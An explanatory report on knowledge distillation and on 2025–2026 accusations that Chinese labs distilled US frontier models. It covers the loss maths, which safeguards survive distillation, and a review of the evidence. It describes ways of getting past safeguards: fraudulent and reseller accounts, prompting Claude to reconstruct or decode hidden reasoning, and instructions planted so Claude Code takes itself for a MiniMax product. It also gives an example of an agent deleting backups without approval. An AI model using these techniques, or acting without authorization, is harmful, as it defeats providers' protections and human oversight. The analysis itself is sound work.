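# Distillation of frontier AI capabilities into unrestricted models by state-linked developers

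## What is distillation, and what can be copied from a model's answers alone?

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Usually the teacher is larger and more capable, and the developer wants a student that performs almost as well but costs much less to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, though they credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version.

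AI companies routinely distill their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) by Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. Academics also distill commercial models for research, which the field largely accepts as long as no competing product results. Distillation is a standard and lawful technique when the teacher's owner agrees, and the US government does not dispute this. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, says in a post quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open AI development.

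Distillation is unauthorized when it breaks the teacher model's terms of use or access rules. It is also called "adversarial distillation" or a "distillation attack". Toner calls this a contractual violation and leaves open whether it could also count as improper acquisition of trade secrets. US companies and agencies accuse several Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale since late 2024, and say the resulting models have the abilities of GPT or Claude without the safeguards. Both parts of that claim depend on what a model can learn from a large collection of another model's answers.

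### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. As an invented example, suppose the text so far is "Take the tablets with a glass of" and only three next words are possible. At a temperature of 1, the teacher gives "water" a probability of 0.70, "milk" 0.25 and "juice" 0.05. At a temperature of 2, the same scores yield 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "water" approaches 1.

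In the original form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce all of these probabilities. Hinton and colleagues worked with image and speech classifiers, which choose between labels instead of words, and used an example to show why the probabilities of wrong answers matter. A good classifier will rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. The teacher's probabilities contain this information, which the label "BMW" alone does not, and they show the student how the teacher generalizes. Since many of the probabilities are tiny, the method raises the temperature of both models during training so that the small ones count for more, then returns the student's temperature to 1 afterwards.

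Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wrote out the quantity to minimize, the loss, for models that produce text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k \in V} q(t_j = k \mid s, t_{<j})\,\log p(t_j = k \mid s, t_{<j})$$

Here $s$ is the prompt, $t_{<j}$ is the text before position $j$, $V$ is the vocabulary, $q$ is the teacher's probability and $p$ the student's. In the example, let the student start at 0.50 for "water", 0.20 for "milk" and 0.30 for "juice". The loss, in natural logarithms, is

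$$-(0.70\ln 0.50 + 0.25\ln 0.20 + 0.05\ln 0.30) \approx 0.95,$$

and it falls to its minimum, about 0.75, when the student's three numbers equal the teacher's.

A small network can learn a surprising amount from a larger one's probabilities. On a standard test of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained alone made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognized 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and 98.6% of them after the researchers raised its built-in bias for that digit, a single number. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to various 2s, 5s and 8s being 3s.

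### Learning from the teacher's written answers

Paying customers of leading models seldom get these probabilities. On OpenAI's developer forum, a post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error users get when they request them: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." A user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Some older models do provide them. According to a post in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, GPT-4.1 nano accepts requests for the 20 most likely tokens at each step. But customers normally get only text, which is all the second form of distillation needs.

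Kim and Rush reached it by a short derivation. They first replaced the probability of each next word with the probability of each complete answer $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{t} q(t \mid s)\,\log p(t \mid s)$$

Nobody can compute this, because the sum runs over every possible answer. So they kept one answer only, the likeliest that a search through the teacher's outputs could find, and called it $\hat{y}$. The sum then collapses to

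$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} \approx -\log p(\hat{y} \mid s).$$

To distill a model from its answers alone, a developer has the trained teacher answer a list of prompts, then trains the student on those answers as though people had written them, using the ordinary loss for training on example text. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) shows that full distillation over complete answers becomes training on the teacher's single best answer when the temperature goes to 0.

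In the tablets example, the teacher writes "water", to which the student gave a probability of 0.50, so the student's loss is $-\ln 0.50 \approx 0.69$. The loss reaches its minimum of 0 when the student is certain of "water". At a temperature of 1, each training step changes the student's score for a word in proportion to the word's target probability minus the student's current probability for it.

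| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from full probabilities | Push from the written answer "water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| milk | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| juice | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The difference is in the row for "milk". The teacher gives "milk" a fairly high probability, so training on the teacher's probabilities raises the student's probability for that word, while training only on the answer "water" lowers it.

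Repeating the request can recover the missing information. If the interface samples its answers from the teacher's ordinary distribution, a thousand requests will return "water" about 700 times, "milk" 250 and "juice" 50, and the average push over those thousand examples is the push in the fourth column. Kim and Rush note in a footnote that, in general, the full loss over complete answers equals the average of $-\log p$ over answers sampled from the teacher. So written answers lose nothing in principle, but they require more requests, and prohibitively many for rare events, since an output with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in a million requests.

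In practice, training a student on one answer per prompt can work well, even though one answer is a crude approximation of the teacher's full range of outputs. In Kim and Rush's German–English measurements, the teacher's top answer held on average only 1.3% of its total probability. Yet on translation from English to German, students that learned from single answers did better than students that learned from the teacher's word-by-word probabilities, and the best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. These were small translation networks, so the result is weak evidence of how much of a frontier model a student could absorb. Training on written answers is also more practical for a rival because it works with any student model, while the word-by-word loss requires both models to divide text into the same vocabulary.

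### Where distillation fits in training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text, which for frontier models runs to trillions of words. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains further on example prompts and answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task repeatedly, its attempts are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

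Distillation from written answers is supervised fine-tuning on examples supplied by the teacher model. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice. Because this is fine-tuning, the student's developer still needs a pretrained model and the chips and staff to train it. Toner likewise says that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot copy a whole model. The weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, are stored in a file of perhaps several terabytes on the provider's machines, and a thief would have to break in to get them.

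Javaheri and colleagues trained small models on mathematics problems and found that reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, while distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. Their explanation is that distillation widens the range of problems the student can solve at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning then makes those occasional successes frequent, which it could not do if they never occurred. They tested the combined method only on students of a few billion parameters or fewer, but developers of much larger models, including DeepSeek, also alternate distillation and reinforcement learning.

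The answers a teacher model gives can include grades and practice tasks as well as solutions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests that had Claude, the company's model, grade answers against a rubric so that its grades could serve as scores in another model's reinforcement learning. It also describes the use of Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks.

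The most valuable answers include a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, which is 21. In the trace, the model divides 1071 by 462, leaving a remainder of 147, then 462 by 147, leaving 21, and then 147 by 21, leaving 0. A student model trained on the trace gets a training signal at each step of a procedure that works for any pair of numbers, whereas one trained only on "21" learns a single fact.

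Providers now withhold models' full reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) states that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. No setting on current Claude models returns the raw trace, and a separate model writes the summary. Customers receive the full reasoning only in encrypted form. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* states that distillers especially want reasoning.

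Developers can get around this. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reconstructed reasoning may differ from what Claude actually used, but Javaheri and colleagues point out that it only has to be about as useful for training as the original.

### Which safeguards leave a mark on the answers

Safeguards are everything that limits a model's use. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several layers, and a student model could learn much more of some layers than of others.

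Refusal, a model's trained tendency to decline certain requests, is the layer of protection inside the model's weights. Developers instill it after pretraining, often by reinforcement learning from human ratings. Because the teacher's refusals are plain text, a student could in principle learn to imitate them as it does other answers. But the teacher produces them only in response to requests it declines, and a developer who wants coding ability sends coding prompts. The developer can also easily find and delete any refusals before training the student.

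Filters sit outside the model. Anthropic runs separate models, called classifiers, that monitor conversations for particular kinds of misuse. When a classifier flags a request, the company can change the answer by adding instructions to the hidden text that steers Claude, or it can block the answer. The student's training data then contains either an answer that reflects some of the filter's influence or a gap where the answer would have been. Blocked answers sometimes come with a label. For example, several Claude models may refuse an attempt to extract their reasoning and return the category "reasoning_extraction" in a field separate from the text. The student doesn't acquire the classifier in either case, since it stays on the provider's servers.

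Account checks and contract terms do not change a model's answers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it bans accounts that break its rules, but code obtained through a false account is identical to code an honest customer bought. The terms of use bind the customer but do not affect what a student model learns from the text.

So even a student model that copied every answer perfectly would gain only the first of these layers, plus any traces the filters had left in the wording. Its developer would have to rebuild the other layers or do without them.

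A trait can also pass from teacher to student through text unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusal inside two small open models, had them answer harmless prompts, and trained fresh copies of the same models on the answers. With the strongest suppression, the copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 complied with 60 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 6 for a copy trained on the unaltered teacher's answers. However, teacher and student were the same model in this experiment, and earlier work suggests that the effect may fail between models with different base models, as when a Chinese developer trains its own model on Claude's answers.

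Authorization behavior is a model's tendency to seek or wait for approval from an entitled person before a consequential act. It differs from refusal, which concerns what a model will do. For example, an AI agent, a model that operates software by itself, might be assigned to free space on a company's server and find that the quickest way is to delete the backups. The company is allowed to delete its backups, but a model with strong authorization behavior would still stop and ask the administrator. Some of this tendency comes from training. Some of the protection comes from the software around the agent, which may block certain commands until a person approves them, and a student does not inherit that software. The trained part shows up only in records of work where the teacher reached such a point and paused, so even a million solved equations would contain no examples of it.

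An unrestricted model carries out requests that its teacher's provider would block, and no outside party can stop it. Whether a student model is unrestricted depends as much on where it runs as on what it learned. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run and alter them. The download does not include filters or account checks, and further training can alter the refusals the model has learned. A developer that keeps its model private and runs it on its own machines has the same freedom.

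### What makes a developer "state-linked"

A state-linked developer is one that a state owns, funds, directs or can compel, or one that supplies the state's security forces. Evidence of one of these links is not evidence of the others. For example, a company with no state shareholders may have no legal way to refuse its government's orders, and a laboratory that depends on state grants may never sell anything to the army.

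Public statements on distillation are often imprecise about these relations. A joint US government warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), names six Chinese companies and describes their campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is weaker than any of the relations above, because a government can know what a company is doing without having ordered or paid for it. Anthropic went further in its February 2026 announcement, referring to foreign labs "subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party", which is a claim of direction or compulsion. It also warned that such labs can feed distilled capabilities into military and intelligence systems, which would make them suppliers, but it did not report a case of this.

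## What are Chinese developers accused of, and how good is the evidence?

Chinese developers are accused of querying US models without permission, training their own models on the answers, and depending on those answers for their products. These are three separate claims, though accusers often make them in the same sentence. A product depended on the answers if it would have been clearly weaker, later or more expensive without them.

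The teacher model's provider can observe queries directly through its records of accounts, payments, network addresses, prompts and answers, although it may struggle to trace a disguised account to its owner. It normally cannot observe training, which happens on the student developer's machines. It is even harder to establish how much the student model depends on the teacher's answers, because the obvious test is to compare it with a version trained without them, and only the developer could do that. An intelligence agency might learn about training from an informant or an intercepted message, but outsiders cannot check intelligence that it keeps secret. The public has only the finished model, whose answers sometimes contain clues about the source of its training data.

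### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, whose training run cost about $5.6 million by the company's own figures. US technology shares fell sharply a week after R1's release.

At the end of that month OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation by DeepSeek, but declined to give details. Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had noticed people taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model) in the autumn of 2024. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said on Fox News that there was "substantial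 evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. A Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026) said that OpenAI also raised the matter privately with US officials soon after R1 appeared.

OpenAI and Microsoft were well placed to see queries, and their account of heavy traffic is credible. But they published no logs, Microsoft only tentatively linked the traffic to DeepSeek, and traffic alone does not show what the buyer did with the data.

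The only public evidence was the models' behavior. Users had noticed in December 2024 that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers might well do that, but so might one trained on ordinary web pages, because by 2024 the web contained a lot of text copied from ChatGPT.

DeepSeek replied in September 2025, when Nature published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, with the referees' questions and the company's answers. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that V3's pretraining data included web pages containing many answers by OpenAI models, so V3 might have absorbed some of their knowledge indirectly. It said it had not added such answers on purpose.

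The paper also reports that DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained V3, with no example answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult US high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Imitation of another model cannot explain the rise, because this stage of training contained no answers to imitate. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning from customers, which would have made copying it difficult. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the paper's referees, told Nature that he could not be certain DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's examples to train R1. He added that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested DeepSeek had not needed them.

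However, DeepSeek's denial to the referees was about reasoning examples, which were only part of R1's training data. The R1 that the public used was a different model from R1-Zero, and DeepSeek also fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. Roughly a quarter of these covered subjects such as writing and factual questions, and DeepSeek took some of that quarter from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. The denial could therefore be true even if DeepSeek trained V3 on GPT-4's answers to everyday questions.

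US critics have sometimes read more into DeepSeek's paper than it supports. In written testimony for a House hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute called R1 the product of the first highly publicized distillation attack and noted that the paper describes using external data to improve the model. External data can come from web pages or hired annotators as well as from a rival's model, so that description is not an admission of distillation.

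### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in February 2026

In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on February 12, 2026, OpenAI formally accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US laboratories and of using the results to train the next generation of R1, the Taipei Times reported. Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* quotes a more cautious passage, in which OpenAI described evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts" at distillation through "new, obfuscated methods". OpenAI could know about attempts from its own accounts, but it would need another source to know which model DeepSeek was training, and neither quotation identifies one.

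Eleven days later, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic said it had matched accounts to laboratories with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and found that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff there. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with its public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

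A provider can make specific findings like these from its own records. They give good reason to believe that people at the three companies queried Claude heavily, although Anthropic did not publish the records. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations.

The laboratories' requests also suggest that they intended to train models on the answers. An ordinary customer has little reason to request thousands of graded answers or invented reasoning traces, both of which are useful for training. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had Claude write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored subjects. The requests do not show which released model, if any, was trained on the answers.

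DeepSeek's share of the total was small. Its 150,000 exchanges were less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it had used to fine-tune R1 a year earlier. That much data could help with a narrow skill, such as grading answers, but seems too small to be the basis of a whole model. The same doubt does not apply to MiniMax's 13 million exchanges.

### Alibaba and the larger counts of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic accused a much bigger company, Alibaba. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic claimed in a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren that people linked to Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5.

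Alibaba did not respond to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, before it published its article on the letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress and said that the whole industry uses distillation. He did not address in either remark whether Alibaba's staff used false accounts. Anthropic accused SenseTime of distillation three months later, so Tian's former employer turned out to have a stake in the matter too.

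That accusation came in Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gives far higher counts than before. All figures below are Anthropic's and are minimums.

| Developer | Period of activity | Exchanges | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before February 23, 2026 | 150,000 | February |
| Moonshot | Before February 23, 2026 | 3.4 million | February |
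| MiniMax | Before February 23, 2026 | 13 million | February |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million | June |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | September |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | September |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | September |

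The two Alibaba rows overlap, so they cannot be added together. The June figure averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. If Alibaba kept that rate from May 1 to June 5, it must then have averaged about 2.3 million a day through the end of July to reach 151 million. Either the campaign's daily rate more than tripled after Anthropic complained to the senators, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed. DeepSeek's July traffic matched its entire February total about every four hours.

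Some of the exchanges in the table may have served purposes other than training. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training, but it also used Claude just to serve customers. DeepSeek did much the same forwarding for selected customers who reached its models through certain coding tools. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering.

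Shared accounts are another source of uncertainty. Many of the laboratories bought access from transfer stations, resellers that relay requests to a US model and hide their origin. According to Anthropic's February report, one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The September report adds that some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore had to decide which company was behind each group of requests, and it did not publish enough for anyone else to repeat the attribution. The Washington think tank SCSP is itself worried about Chinese distillation, but its report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* describes the earlier counts as a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

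The September report gives no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A developer that buys transcripts doesn't need to query the teacher model itself, so the teacher's provider sees only the original customers. Anthropic also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the reseller's purpose was to collect customers' exchanges for training. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on the reseller's odd choice of products and concealed ownership.

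The September report also goes further on training than the earlier ones. Anthropic says that Alibaba added a fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write its reasoning between text tags, then converted the transcripts into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It says that Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered reasoning that Anthropic had hidden. Claude's answers carried a coded reference to the hidden text, and the two laboratories fed saved references into new sessions and had Claude turn them back into readable reasoning. Anthropic also says that Xiaomi replayed its own users' sessions through Claude to make data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

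Anthropic does not explain case by case how it knows what happened on its rivals' machines, but its report suggests that it could tell because several of the laboratories used Claude to build the systems that processed Claude's answers. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor training runs. Zhipu had Claude clean captured reasoning traces and filter training data, and Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges passing through the cleaning step in ten days. A laboratory that gives Claude such work must send it code, file names and sometimes results, all of which reach Anthropic's servers. This would be much better evidence of training than a count of queries. Anthropic's wording still varies. It states as fact that Alibaba trained Qwen on the transcripts, but says only that Zhipu "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training.

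### Moonshot, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

In the White House's most specific accusation, Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, alleged on July 22, 2026 that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful publicly available model, through large-scale distillation. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports the administration's claim that Moonshot had incorporated Fable's outputs into its own work. Axios identified the alleged copy as Moonshot's new Kimi model and reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and two other senior officials made similar claims that week.

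The White House has no Claude account logs of its own, so it must have relied on Anthropic, another company or intelligence. Anthropic's September report does not confirm the claim. According to the report, the requests in the Moonshot case went overwhelmingly to Opus, a less powerful line of Claude models. Anthropic also states that only one of the report's misuse cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and that was the Zhipu case. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model.

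This does not refute Kratsios. Anthropic presents its cases only as examples, and Moonshot may have obtained Fable's answers from a reseller that Anthropic could not connect to it. The government may also have unreleased evidence. But Anthropic, which has the best view of Fable's traffic, described Moonshot's conduct at length two months later without repeating the government's most important detail.

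The release dates also limit how much Fable could have contributed to Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9. The US government forced the company to withdraw it on June 12, and it returned on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. Fable had therefore been on sale for less than four weeks when Kratsios spoke, and K3 was already out. A developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model on new answers within days, so the accusation could be true, but Fable cannot have affected the long pretraining that came before.

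OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. In the week of Kratsios's statement, its co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, Axios reported. By September 30, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation to improve its models, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). OpenAI is a second provider with its own logs, so its accusation makes it more likely that Moonshot queried US models on a large scale, but it provides no further evidence about Fable.

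Beijing responded to the July accusation by accusing US AI firms of training models on Chinese examples, according to an AFP story published five days after Kratsios's statement (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). The charge may be true, but it has no bearing on what Moonshot did.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

The US government's accusations became more specific during the year. In April, a White House memo accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation but named no company, and the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. On September 8, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published their joint advisory, which names six companies and lists the US models that each allegedly distilled.

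| Company | Alleged period | US model families | Products named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | R1, V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT | None |

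NSA, CISA and FBI allege that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software and planted instructions meant to convince the tool that it was a MiniMax product. They also say that Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, took billions of tokens of data from GPT-5.5. This fits Anthropic's account that Zhipu turned to another US company's leading model when Fable's safeguards hindered it.

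Agreement of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks, because the advisory may partly restate what the companies told the agencies. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, and the April memo promised closer exchange between government and industry. The advisory is independent confirmation only if the agencies learned of the same events in another way. They may have, but the company-by-company account does not distinguish statements based on company logs from those based on intelligence.

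The DeepSeek entry is the easiest to test because the models' release dates are public. The advisory says DeepSeek distilled twelve listed US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. V3 first appeared on December 26, 2024, and R1 on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek later released updated versions under related names, and the table shows the first such release after each US model came out.

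| Listed US model | Release | Next DeepSeek R1 or V3 release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 26, 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 26, 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 24, 2025 | V3-0324, March 24, 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1-0528, May 28, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | R1-0528, May 28, 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | V3.1, August 21, 2025 |
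| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | V3.1, August 21, 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | V3.1, August 21, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | V3.2, December 1, 2025 |

The remaining two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI sold no products under those names. The first could be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second is presumably GPT-4.1 nano, also from April 2025.

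At most three of the twelve models existed when DeepSeek released the original R1, the model that made the company famous, so the other nine cannot have contributed to it. Four of those nine came out after June 2025, outside the period the advisory gives.

"R1" and "V3" probably stand for whole families, including the updates. The MiniMax entry shows the same pattern. It lists Gemini 3 Pro as a source for M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. The claim makes sense only if the agencies mean a later version of M2. On this reading the DeepSeek list is possible, though the timing is often tight. DeepSeek would have had six days to use Claude Sonnet 4 in the May version of R1, or would have used it in V3.1 that August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed only to the V3.2 of December 2025, which is well after "mid-2025", so the advisory's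 dates would still be wrong.

The agencies may also have known which US models DeepSeek had queried and attributed the answers to its two best-known products, without evidence of which answers were used to train which product. Some details of the lists suggest that the agencies copied names from raw records without reconciling them. Moonshot's list includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which is Google's nickname for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from August 2025, which Moonshot could have distilled on its own computers without an OpenAI account.

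These problems make the lists poor evidence of which US model contributed to which Chinese one, but they do not show that the campaigns did not happen. Yet the advisory seemed so detailed because it linked particular models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* called the company-level detail "unusually specific".

The same dates affect the advisory's argument about cost. NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained through distillation. The figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, and V3 could have drawn on only two or three of the listed models. DeepSeek also states in that report that the sum covers the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, including those on data. It therefore did not present $5.6 million as the full cost of building V3, and readers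 who took it that way were mistaken.

Beijing rejected the advisory as a whole without addressing its details. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique through which models everywhere learn from one another, and that Washington applies a double standard by calling it an attack (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). This argument defends distillation in general, which the US government also accepts, without denying that Chinese companies distilled US models or addressing the claims about false accounts and stolen payment cards. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

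### Did the products depend on the answers?

The boldest American claims are about how much Chinese developers depend on US models. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from US models. The September advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, an inference from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Treasury Secretary Bessent made the broadest claim, telling an audience in Dallas that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to ABC News.

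Scale is weak evidence of dependence, because it shows that a company valued the answers enough to pay and take risks for them, but not how the model would have performed without them. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it sells a competing product and supports limits on chip exports to China. The February report argues that apparent Chinese progress should not count as proof that those limits have failed. The White House memo of April was more restrained than the later statements. According to Defense One, it said that models built through covert distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can seem comparable on selected tests.

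The most developed Chinese rebuttal is Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). It accepts that distillation can be a shortcut but argues that distillation cannot explain the advances for which Chinese models are best known. DeepSeek designed new forms of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another, that reduce the cost of running a model on long documents. A model's answers contain no description of its internal design, so DeepSeek cannot have obtained these inventions by querying Claude or GPT. This is a sound argument against the claim that Chinese models are mere copies. But the accusation is mostly about the use of rivals' answers, and a model with an original design can still owe much of its skill to them.

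Fudan University's essay also gives examples of an alleged American double standard. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained the models Alpaca and Vicuna on outputs from OpenAI's models or on users' conversations with them. The US company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and admitted this only after developers found the Kimi name in the software's responses. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The Cursor case is a loose parallel, because Kimi K2.5 has open weights. All of these examples concern whether the Americans are entitled to complain, not whether their accusations are true.

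SCSP warns that convergence between US and Chinese models does not show how much of China's gain came from distillation and how much from its own progress. It compares the two countries' best models on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 tests. China's best model was about 26 points behind in September 2023, about 3 points behind when R1 came out in January 2025, and about 9 points behind in November 2025. In a later comparison, Kimi K3 scored 158 and Claude Fable 5 scored 163.

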